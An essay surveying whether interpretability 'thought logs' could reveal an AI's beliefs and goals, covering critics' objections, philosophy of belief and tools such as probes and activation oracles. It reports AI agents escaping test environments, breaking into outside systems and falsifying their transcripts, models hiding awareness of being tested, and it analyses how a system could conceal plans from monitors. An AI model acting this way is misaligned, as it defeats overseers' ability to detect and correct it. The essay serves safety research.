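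It's less clear that these findings hold for the systems that matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admires Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose architectures aren't public. The post also cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. This helps anyone who wants a short description of what a model normally does. But the loss is an average, and a dangerous goal that was active in one conversation in a million would barely affect it.

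Hilton's figure of less than 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, so they may not conflict. Someone could know the job of nearly every employee at a company and have no idea why it decided to close a factory. Cammarata says his news isn't a full solution and it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. They matter a lot for a thought log, because a neuron that adds "John" supplies only a concept. An auditor would still have to find out which proposition about John the model was representing, and whether the model believed it.

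### Why two laboratories changed direction

Ten months before Cammarata's essay, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had explained why they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged largely by how well they reproduced a model's activations. Some error always remained, and the team couldn't say how much was acceptable. In practical tasks, they found autoencoders good at turning up things nobody had expected, but simpler methods were better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

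The team listed several other obstacles, including superposition and self-repair. In self-repair, some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others, so experiments give misleading results. Models were also doing more of their work over long conversations and with outside tools, which made the process harder to follow.

More capable models had also given the team more useful work to do. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour because it had become good at recognising the tests. Researchers then weakened that recognition by taking the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts and subtracting it, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They learned something important about the model despite having a very incomplete understanding of it. Nanda now describes completely reverse-engineering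 a model to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow view of how interpretability could help.

The team say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals are achievable with time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop trying. Nanda sounded gloomier in an interview with Wiblin, who described the most ambitious vision as "probably dead" in his summary.

The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach could make the pessimism self-fulfilling. On this view, research that has to beat black-box methods on a practical measure will survive by doing so, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. If strong assurance requires deep understanding, a field that rewards only quick results might never achieve it. The DeepMind team replies that understanding can be tested too. For example, some researchers give a model a hidden goal and see whether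 others who haven't been told the goal can find it.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that his team used to aim to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

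Lindsey begins by explaining why such work is needed now. Besides the worry that models' written reasoning will become less informative, he mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Somebody has to find out why and explain it publicly. Developers also want to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. These reasons to put urgent work first would apply even if full understanding were achievable in twenty years.

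Anthropic's researchers no longer treat a full account of the network as the main way to reach Amodei's target. This change doesn't mean that Anthropic has given up on the target, since monitoring models for hidden problems is close to what he asked for.

### Whether their reasons touch the argument in principle

Chalmers argues that an interpreter with a complete theory and complete facts could work out a system's attitudes. Neither laboratory's reasons count against that conditional claim. Self-repair, for example, makes it hard to discover what a state does by removing it, but the state may still have a definite role. Outside tools and long conversations add to the facts an interpreter needs, but Chalmers already includes a system's inputs, outputs, history and surroundings among those facts.

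Their reasons count against relying on the argument for assurance. A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model needs an actual reading of the model's thoughts. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most tasks within two to five years.

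Cammarata's hypothesis is the best reason to think the gap could narrow. If he is right, superposition is much less of an obstacle than the DeepMind team believed, and researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder's errors. They would still need a way to infer beliefs and goals from neurons they can interpret, which a psychosemantic theory was supposed to provide.

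## The view that a log fails against the systems that matter most

Some critics expect thought logs to work on AI systems too weak to do much harm, and to fail on those capable of serious harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, will kill everyone. Several entries are about reading an AI's thoughts.

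Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, took up some of these entries a year later in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He disagreed with most of the twenty ways Nanda had listed in which interpretability might reduce risk. He admitted that he had tended to overstate his claims so that readers could object. He also said he had tried to rebut Yudkowsky's points about interpretability and had mostly failed.

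Part of Segerie's critique has held up well, since Nanda himself no longer expects interpretability to detect deception reliably. But Segerie also wrote that interpretability hadn't yet taught anyone anything about deception, and that if DeepMind ever found a deceptive model, it would probably do so through ordinary prompting. That prediction looks weaker now that Anthropic has used autoencoders to find cases in which a Claude model believed it was being tested and didn't mention it.

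### Reliable on weak systems, unreliable on strong ones

Yudkowsky complains that a graph of where a network directs its attention doesn't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" A thought log would at least be relevant to that question, because planning involves goals and beliefs. But he doubts that we could learn much about a strong system from an answer we got from a weak one.

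A system can seriously consider overthrowing its developers only once it expects to succeed. Before that, it might represent the idea while writing a novel, but it would have little reason to act on it. So researchers who test a log on weak systems never see how the log handles the thought they most need it to record. Yudkowsky also thinks capabilities may rise quickly, and that many of the patterns safety researchers had relied on would then fail at about the same time.

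This makes it hard to know a log's detection rate. To measure it, researchers need systems whose goals they already know, such as models they have deliberately given a flaw. They have to assume that the same rate holds for a far more capable system whose goals they don't know.

Segerie adds a case in which a log could be both blank and accurate. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who points out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A model might cooperate because it has concluded that pleasing its overseer is generally a good way to gain influence, yet have no plan for what to do without an overseer, just as a factory's cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The log would be blank because there was no plan to record, but that would be little evidence of how the model would behave without an overseer. A log of dispositional attitudes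 might record the general strategy, if the logger could find it in the weights.

Current tools already do worse on harder cases. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) cites the view of Google DeepMind's interpretability team that few current methods work well on the behaviour that now matters most, such as a large model reasoning at length in a complicated setting. Better methods could narrow this gap, and it doesn't show that more capable systems are always harder to read. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Size alone may therefore not be the obstacle, although nobody has suggested that those models were trying to stay unreadable.

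### Warnings that nobody acts on

Suppose a log shows that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people, and its developer switches it off. Yudkowsky objects that the developer still doesn't know how to build a more capable system without such plans. If DeepMind refused to run the system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroyed the world two years later, he argues, the warning would only have let people die "with more dignity".

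Segerie makes a similar point about Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. Reading Voldemort's mind wouldn't make you safe. You would still have to lock him up, and you would much rather never have met him. Segerie concludes that coordination, which would let developers avoid building such systems, is worth far more than tools for reading them.

This objection applies equally to a behavioural test that detected the same plan, so it doesn't show that a log is worse than any other source of warning. It does mean that a log's value depends on how developers respond to what it reveals.

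Alarms might also make coordination easier. Segerie himself lists monitoring for deception as a promising project, because "AI coordination needs clear wins". In the summer of 2026, the public learned that swarms of AI agents built by leading companies had broken out of containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies noticing. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes an industry eager for better oversight as a result. But those companies were reacting to harm that had already happened, and a log entry about a plan that no system had carried out would be much easier to dismiss.

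### Entries that people cannot read or do not recognise as dangerous

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's thoughts are likely to be "incredibly alien", so they wouldn't translate well into human terms even if we could see the thoughts behind the numbers. He also argues against training powerful systems by imitating human writing, because words capture only the surface of human thought. This argument bears on thought logs too, since a log written in sentences could hold only what sentences can express.

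One of his examples is an air conditioner. If you showed the correct design to somebody in the thirteenth century, they wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know. Likewise, people might see every step of a superhuman plan without understanding what it would do.

Unlike a design, a thought log also records what the system expects to happen. The log of an air conditioner's inventor would include the belief that the machine will cool the room, which a thirteenth-century reader could understand. A plan that relied on unknown biology might be logged alongside the expectation that many people will die. So people may be able to understand what a system is trying to achieve even when they can't follow how it would do it.

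This reply fails if the system's goal is also foreign to us. Suppose a system has a goal that no human has a word for, and achieving it poisons a river as a side effect. Unless the system also represents the people downstream, they might not appear in its log. At best, a reader would find an entry for an important goal that the logger couldn't translate. That would be a good reason to stop the system, but only if such entries were rare.

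How alien these thoughts are probably depends on how developers train the system. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3, an early language model, when he said nobody knew what it was thinking. If Cammarata is even roughly right about neurons, many of the concepts in much larger language models are familiar. But those models learned mostly from human writing. Segerie expected more trouble from systems trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and error from rewards. Findings about language models may not carry over to those systems.

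Segerie also describes dangers that a reader could miss in a log written in ordinary words. His first example is a part of a network that responds to guns, which might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous guns. A thought log handles that case fairly well, because it records the system's attitude as well as the concept. But he also argues that a system can be deceptive even if no single part of it is dangerous, and a deceptive system's log might likewise contain no single dangerous entry. In another of his examples, an AI follows the instructions in a recipe book. Its log could accurately record that goal, but a reader would also have to read the book to learn what the AI was about to do.

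### Selection, concealment and tampering

In the cases so far, nothing has been working against the log. Evasion can have three causes, which damage a log in different ways:

- Selection: training favours whatever the log doesn't show, although the system has no intention of hiding anything.
- Concealment: the system itself acts to keep something out of the log.
- Tampering: the system or somebody else corrupts the record, or people's reading of it, after the fact.

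Yudkowsky's best-known point about interpretability is that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose a company finds that its sales model has the goal of overcharging customers, and trains it with a penalty each time that goal appears in the log. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, and the score is the same whether the model loses the goal or keeps it in a form the log doesn't pick up. Yudkowsky expects some of both in practice.

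After this training, the log will show no goal of overcharging whether or not the model still has it. The company can therefore no longer use the log as evidence on this question and would have to look at something else, such as its customers' bills. Neither the company nor the model was dishonest, since the company was trying to fix a real problem and the model did only what training rewarded.

Developers can avoid much of this by not training on the log, but using it only for checking can still create some selection pressure. If a company retrains its model whenever the log raises an alarm, and releases the first version that passes, it has selected that version partly by the log. The effect is probably small after two attempts and could be large after two thousand. A second log used for neither training nor selection would help, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the first.

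A system that hides one plan from its log has no reason to hide what it thinks about cookery or tax law, so the log would still record those thoughts correctly. If researchers checked a random sample of entries and found that 99 percent were accurate, they might trust the log despite having learned almost nothing about its accuracy on the one subject the system was hiding. An alarming entry would still deserve attention, but the absence of such entries would be much weaker evidence that the system was safe.

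Tampering is different because it makes alarms unreliable too. Once people know that somebody could have altered a record, they can't be sure that any entry is real, whether it is worrying or reassuring, and that includes earlier entries. Misreading the log creates the same problem. A full log would be far too long for people to read, so another AI system would probably summarise it, and a false summary could do as much harm as a false record.

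Falsified written records have already turned up in a real case. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

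The agents wrote those transcripts themselves. A separate system produces a thought log, so developers could keep the log where the monitored system can't reach it. Preventing tampering is therefore mostly a matter of ordinary computer security and doesn't require progress in reading thoughts.

### From "could evade" to "worthless"

The July incident is poor evidence that monitoring fails, though Henry heard a physicist, Barak Shoshany, say it had "disproven" containment and monitoring. The system OpenAI now uses to monitor written reasoning wasn't running at the time. OpenAI reports that this system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents did, however, falsify some of their records.

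The incident is no evidence about thought logs. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the main model's activations during it, and METR couldn't query the model afterwards. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with colleagues from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability".

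A critic who claims the log is worthless has to show more than that a system could evade it. To conceal a thought, the system would need to be able to hide it, have a motive to do so, know enough about the log, and succeed every time it matters.

Ability is the hardest to judge. Language models can write false sentences, but controlling what another program can read from their activations is a different skill. A model might be excellent at chemistry and bad at this. Yudkowsky would answer that a system far more capable than people should be good at both. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon the skill will appear.

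A system can have a motive to mislead its readers without wanting to take over the world or knowing who those readers are. The agents in the July incident cared how their transcripts looked because they believed a scorer would read them, but there was no such scorer. A future system could learn about thought logs in general from published research and still not know which activations its developers read, or how often.

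Hiding plans from a log every time would be hard. If each attempt independently worked 99 percent of the time, the system would probably fail at least once in 300 attempts. A system with a method that always worked wouldn't fail, but it would have had to find that method without being noticed. The intention to hide something is itself an attitude that a log might record, and a system just starting to learn concealment may not be able to hide that intention.

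Selection does not require most of these conditions. Training could remove a goal from the log even if the system had no motive to hide it, no knowledge of the log, and no intention that the log could record. This arguably makes selection a more immediate worry than concealment, since it doesn't depend on a scheming system. But it does depend on developers' choices, which they can change.

The inference that a log is "worthless" is thus strongest for the systems Yudkowsky has in mind, which are capable enough to meet all four conditions, and much weaker for the systems that come before them. A log that helped developers catch one of those earlier systems would still be useful, unless they took the absence of warnings about later systems as reassurance. Segerie worried about this false sense of control. He pointed to methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's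 decision, most of which turned out to be misleading.

### What hiding might cost a system

Even if a system could hide a thought from the log, doing so might make its plans worse. A thought that is useful for planning has to be available to the parts of the system that make plans, and the system might be able to hide it only by storing it awkwardly or thinking about it less. The thought might also show up elsewhere, such as in the system's writing or actions.

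Segerie made a version of this argument in 2023. He thought the first human-level AI would have to write out some of its reasoning to plan effectively how to destroy the world, so people could watch the writing instead of the activations. He put the chance that such systems would work roughly this way at about 60 percent, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, put it at 20 percent. Both figures are guesses, and a threefold gap between two people who take the idea seriously suggests that nobody should rely on the idea.

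Cammarata's image models also provide a little indirect evidence that a system might perform worse if it made itself less readable. Their neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect of changes meant to improve learning, so networks may tend to perform better when their parts are readable. But nothing was pushing those networks to become unreadable. To find out whether hiding hurts performance, engineers would have to apply that pressure and measure the effect.

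A loss of ability would also help only if somebody noticed it. Developers don't know in advance how good a new model should be, so a model that lost 2 percent of its performance by hiding something could just look slightly disappointing. A very capable system could lose much more than that and still be better than people at what it was trying to do.

The July incident better supports the idea that a hidden plan will show up elsewhere. The agents had some interest in how their records looked, but OpenAI judged that their written reasoning would have exposed them. This is one company's view of what its own monitor would have done, and the agents weren't superhuman. Yudkowsky argues that visible behaviour would be no help with superhuman systems either, because a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead the people watching.

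## The doubt that there is one correct list of thoughts

A system can hide its real goal only if it has one. Yudkowsky and the people who disagree with him all assume that it does when they argue about whether the goal would show up in a log. Some philosophers doubt this, because they think two interpreters could know everything about a system, write down different lists of its beliefs and goals, and both be as right as anyone could be.

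### Rival interpretations that fit all the evidence

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by observing what people say and when. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. Asking further questions doesn't settle this, since the linguist has to translate those too and can adjust their translations to fit either reading of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

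Donald Davidson found a similar problem with beliefs. Suppose a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, sails past and your friend admires the "yawl", which is a different kind. She may have mistaken the boat, or she may use "yawl" to mean what you call a ketch. Her remark fits either explanation. Davidson's interpreter looks for the overall assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings that makes the speaker most reasonable, but several assignments could make her equally reasonable.

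Interpreters can also trade beliefs off against desires without changing the behavior they predict. Suppose an assistant warns people about wild mushrooms. A warning always causes 5 points of annoyance, and the assistant gives one whenever its estimate of the chance of poisoning, multiplied by how bad it considers poisoning, is more than 5. One interpreter puts the chance at 0.1 and the badness at 100, and another puts them at 0.5 and 20. Both products are 10, so both interpreters predict a warning. If the second interpreter always multiplies the first one's credence by five and divides the badness by five, they will agree about every decision of this kind. But in the second interpreter's log, the assistant thinks poisoning is much more likely and cares much less about it than in the first's.

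Economists try to separate people's beliefs from their desires by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses this old problem to challenge thought logging. It considers interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whichever ones make the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several incompatible sets of attitudes do this equally well, there may be no single sequence of thoughts for a logger to recover, and the log's contents will depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. The paper ends with a choice between rejecting interpretivism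 and justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes.

Chalmers can reject interpretivism because he thinks that what a state represents depends partly on the information it carries. This reply works better for beliefs than for goals, which seem to depend mostly on how a state is used and so remain open to several interpretations.

Assuming ideal rationality also creates a problem, because the interpreter then has to find a reason for everything a model does. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) argues that some of what language models do is better explained in non-rational terms, so the interpreter could invent a belief to account for a glitch.

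### One record and two goals

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant with an automatic grader, which runs tests on the code. In 10,000 recorded tasks, the grader rewarded only the answers that helped the user. One interpreter logs "goal: help the user", and another logs "goal: produce what the grader rewards". Each goal explains all 10,000 answers. The two goals would lead to different actions only if the grader made a mistake, such as passing faulty code because of a bug in its tests, and the record contains no such case.

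Even a case like that might not settle the question, because either interpreter can change the beliefs they attribute to the assistant. If the assistant submits the faulty code, the first can say it meant to help and thought the code worked. If it submits good code that the grader rejects, the second can say it misjudged the grader. Over a hundred such cases, though, one of them would probably have to attribute many such errors to the assistant.

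Researchers can also look inside the network. They might find one state that tracks what the user needs and another that tracks the expected grade, and they could then alter each in turn. If the assistant's answers changed only when the grade state was altered, the second interpretation would be much more likely.

Internal evidence can also fit several explanations equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability give a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour, and found that they don't. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed causal tests of whether they matched the network. This doesn't show that goals are equally ambiguous. Two different circuits might serve the same goal, and researchers comparing two goals can also try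 new cases instead of explaining a fixed behaviour.

The assistant may also have no separate states for the two goals. Helping the user and pleasing the grader always went together in training, so it may have a single state that amounts to "good answer" and serves both goals. In that case, looking harder wouldn't reveal which goal it really had.

These possibilities call for different responses. If the assistant represents the expected grade separately and nobody has noticed, there is a right answer about its goal that the interpreters don't know. If it has only the one state, there may be no right answer, but the company can still find out what the assistant would do with a buggy test by giving it one.

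The conference paper moves rather quickly from the claim that the evidence leaves several interpretations open to the claim that there may be no unique list to recover. The second claim follows only if the interpretations would fit equally well given all possible evidence, including the network's internals and every untried case. The choice between them would then matter less for safety, because they would all give the same predictions. Davidson compared this to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The two goals in the example are more worrying because their predictions differ in some cases.

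### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein offer a way to narrow down the candidates, at least for beliefs. They propose four standards for an internal state:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and doesn't change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
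- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If nothing in a model meets them, Herrmann and Levinstein don't think it would help much to say that the model has beliefs.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

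No single standard is enough, because other properties can coincide with truth, just as pleasing the grader coincided with helping the user. Accuracy tests need sentences with agreed answers, and most of those answers are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a sentence as true. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had detected a property that matched truth only on the original sentences. Adding negations was enough to separate that property from truth, but separating truth from a property such as "accepted by scientists" would be much harder.

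Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should assign probability 1 to its being either even or odd. However, this test may not distinguish "this is true" from "most Westerners believe this", because the two can be roughly equally coherent.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that even a state that meets all four standards might be acceptance rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for practical purposes, without necessarily believing it. Suppose a model answers as if a user is an adult. If it merely accepts this, it might drop the assumption when the user asks about something dangerous. If it believes this, higher stakes shouldn't change its belief, but evidence about the user's age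 should. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief, so researchers also need to watch how models behave as the stakes and the evidence change.

The standards also don't establish what the coding assistant's goal is. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to tell the truth or to deceive.

### Whether belief and desire are the right categories

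Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from folk psychology, which science may eventually discard. This view is called eliminativism. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a related argument about neural networks in 1990. We normally treat beliefs as separate items, so that we can ask which of two beliefs somebody acted on. Ramsey, Stich and Garon described a small network trained to judge the truth of sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur". It stored them all in the same weights, and no part of it was the belief that dogs have fur. They argued that if human minds turned out to work like this, there would be no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

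Research on refusals suggests similar problems arise in modern models. Philosopher Anna Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* describes a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Later work found many such directions, some of which may affect the model's reason for refusing, such as company policy or its role as a responsible assistant. A log with one entry for "wants to refuse" would not distinguish between these reasons.

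Tsvetkov argues that ambiguity builds up in three steps, because a logger must identify which concepts are active, how they combine into a proposition, and what attitude the model has to it. With only three plausible readings at each step, one activation would have 27 possible entries. Her argument relies partly on superposition, so the first step would be less ambiguous if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function.

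She also questions whether networks contain propositions at all. When a model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, it seems to attach matching tags to Bob and Peru, and different ones to Alice and Laos. A probe can use the tags to reconstruct "Bob lives in Peru". But Tsvetkov compares this to giving two files the same folder label, which doesn't merge them into one file. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without anything like sentences inside it. Reliable tags may well be enough for a safety team to link Bob to Peru, but the team would need other evidence to tell whether he lives there or has just fled.

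Chalmers replies to eliminativism mainly by refining the categories. His generalized attitudes don't require a mind, and they don't have to match human belief and desire. They can include map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of where things are, which can be accurate or inaccurate without resembling a sentence. He thinks any useful account of an AI system will need something like goals and models of the world, whatever we call them.

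Tsvetkov replies that nobody can assess these new attitudes until someone says exactly what it takes to have one. They lose the familiarity that made propositional interpretability attractive if they are too unlike ordinary beliefs and desires, but may be just as hard to find in a network if they are too similar.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether language models have even ordinary beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find some signs that they do but call the data inconclusive. One difficulty is that a model's answer can change with the wording of a question. Chalmers suggests treating such a model like a person who half believes something. On that view, a good log would record that the belief is unstable instead of picking one answer.

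### Thoughts that depend on the surroundings

According to externalism, the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. If so, two identical systems could have different thoughts. For example, two copies of a banking assistant could have exactly the same activations while one is connected to a real bank and the other to a simulation. Both intend to empty account 42, but only the first has an intention about anybody's money. A log based on activations alone would be the same for both.

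Chalmers thinks that thoughts also have narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal state, so the two copies share it. A logger could record it with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For the assistant, the entry might be "empty the account labelled 42". That entry would usually be enough to predict what either copy will try to do, and the bank can look up what each one is connected to.

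Comparing logs over time could be harder. On one popular view, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) mention a well-known problem with this view, that changing one connection might change every meaning in the system. If a company retrained its assistant, the word "customer" in the log might mean something slightly different afterwards, even if every entry looked the same.

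### The same belief, computed differently

Some readers of Chalmers's paper objected that a thought log would leave out differences that matter for prediction. Suppose two networks believe that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. One has memorised this, and the other works it out from the bridge's span and the strength of its steel. Their logs could contain the same entry. If engineers report that the steel has rusted, the second network will probably drop the belief, while the first may go on sending lorries across.

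Tsvetkov describes a real case in which correct answers hid an odd computation. Researchers trained a network on routes through Manhattan, and it learned to give correct directions. But when they reconstructed the street map that its directions implied, the map contained impossible streets. A log of the network's beliefs about each turn might have looked fine for many journeys.

The critics would rather describe a network's circuits. Barez and colleagues explain that a circuit account describes how a model's parts combine and transform information across its layers. Such an account would distinguish the two bridge networks. One critic considered keeping the log but restricting it to beliefs that a network can derive with little computation, then wondered what the restricted log would add to a description of the circuits. Another reader replied that nobody knows how to get from circuits to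 the statements people most want to rule out, such as the statement that a system is scheming against them.

Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks the same behaviour can have several good explanations. He grants that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes. But an account of its attitudes is easier for people to understand, gives the system's reasons, and can reveal patterns that the details obscure. His proposed extensions to thought logging would also help with the bridge, because a log that recorded reasons would link the second network's belief to the strength of the steel.

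### What the doubts would cost a safety user

Even if no system ever tried to hide anything, a company couldn't rely on the entry "goal: help the user" in the coding assistant's log, because the rival goal fits the same record. Reading more activations makes up for partial coverage, but another 10,000 ordinary tasks would fit both goals as well as the first 10,000 did. A more useful log would list both goals and describe a case where they would lead to different behavior, so that the company could test that case before release. The company would have to pay for those tests, and it might not think of every rival goal.

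If belief and desire are the wrong categories, the log's entries will look more precise than they are. The company could check this by testing whether the entries predict what the system will do in new situations. Accident investigators would have a harder time, since they might ask which belief led a system to delete a database when no single belief did.

Externalism is probably the easiest of these problems to handle, because a company normally knows whether its assistant is connected to a real bank. Differences in computation could be much harder, because an entry can be correct on the day of the safety review and still be a poor guide to what the system will do when the facts change. Reviewers would have to change some facts and see which beliefs change with them.

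## How much of a model's thinking current methods capture

To find out which of a network's beliefs change with the facts, reviewers first need some way of reading those beliefs. No existing tool produces a log like the one in the chess example, but several recover parts of one. They differ in four respects that matter to a safety team:

- whether they report whole propositions, such as *the user is a child*, or only concepts, such as *child*
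- which attitudes they cover, since a tool could find beliefs and miss goals
- whether they can turn up a thought that nobody asked about
- how researchers can check that the output is true.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When Chalmers wrote in January 2025, probes and sparse autoencoders were two of the main tools for reading activations. To make a probe, researchers collect activations from cases where they know the answer and train a classifier to tell the cases apart. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello. One probe detected whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe detected a white tile there instead, the network made moves that suited a white tile, so the probe had found something the network used.

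The Othello probe decodes one whole proposition. Researchers have to train another probe for each further proposition, and to do so they must know when that proposition is true. This is easy for an Othello board but much harder for goals, because nobody has a set of activations labelled with the goals a language model actually had at the time.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, needed fewer probes because they assembled propositions from parts. They gave a language model short passages about two people and used probes to pick out names, countries, jobs and foods. A separate measure compared the tags the model uses to link a name to a country. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method recovers who has which job. The probes were trained on very simple sentences but also worked on short stories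 and Spanish translations, scoring within 10 percent of prompting the model for the same facts. When the text contained planted misleading instructions, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers.

The method covers three relations: where people live, what work they do and what they like to eat. It identifies even these indirectly. For example, it labels a person as living in any country linked to their name, because countries appear in the passages only as places where people live.

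Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance. They represent an activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set, and researchers then work out what each unit responds to. In the 2024 study of a Claude model that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could also activate it. Only a little over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own unit.

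Chalmers suggests running such an autoencoder while a model works and recording which units are active at each token. The record could include things nobody had asked about, but it would mostly list concepts and would not clearly show the model's attitudes. For example, one unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can flatter people without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of flattery.

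### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations into the oracle's own processing in place of words, then added a question in ordinary English. They trained the oracle on about a million examples. In roughly 600,000, it had to supply the words that came just before or after the activations in a text. The rest were questions about, for example, the mood of a film review or the instructions a model was following.

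The researchers then tested their oracles on twenty models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for a fact such as her favourite food. The oracles were right about 14 percent of the time on openly available models and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the answers weren't in the prompt and the oracle had not been trained on activations from the retrained models.

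An oracle answers in sentences, and people can ask it about goals as easily as about beliefs, but someone usually has to think of the question. It also tends to answer even when the activations don't contain the information, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

The forum post *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports less encouraging results from oracles for the Qwen3 models. In one test, the researchers gave a model some maths problems that were complete and others that lacked a necessary figure. They found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred naturally in the model's reasoning about both kinds of problem. The model's underlying state should have differed between the two kinds even where the words were the same. The oracle gave both the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never correctly identified the missing information.

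One explanation is that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the nearby text, which is what most of its training examples required. Its own weights may also already contain the answer. Qwen models tend to give evasive answers about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, and the researchers hoped that an oracle would reveal what the model left out. But they had made the oracle from Qwen itself, and it sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations, so its answers were poor evidence of the other model's thinking.

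The oracles did detect some things that the text didn't show. When the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly towards the concept of pirates, the oracle detected the change while the model's writing still looked normal. Training oracles on examples chosen to discourage guessing from nearby text also seems to help. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a later paper that used this approach, reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invented answers.

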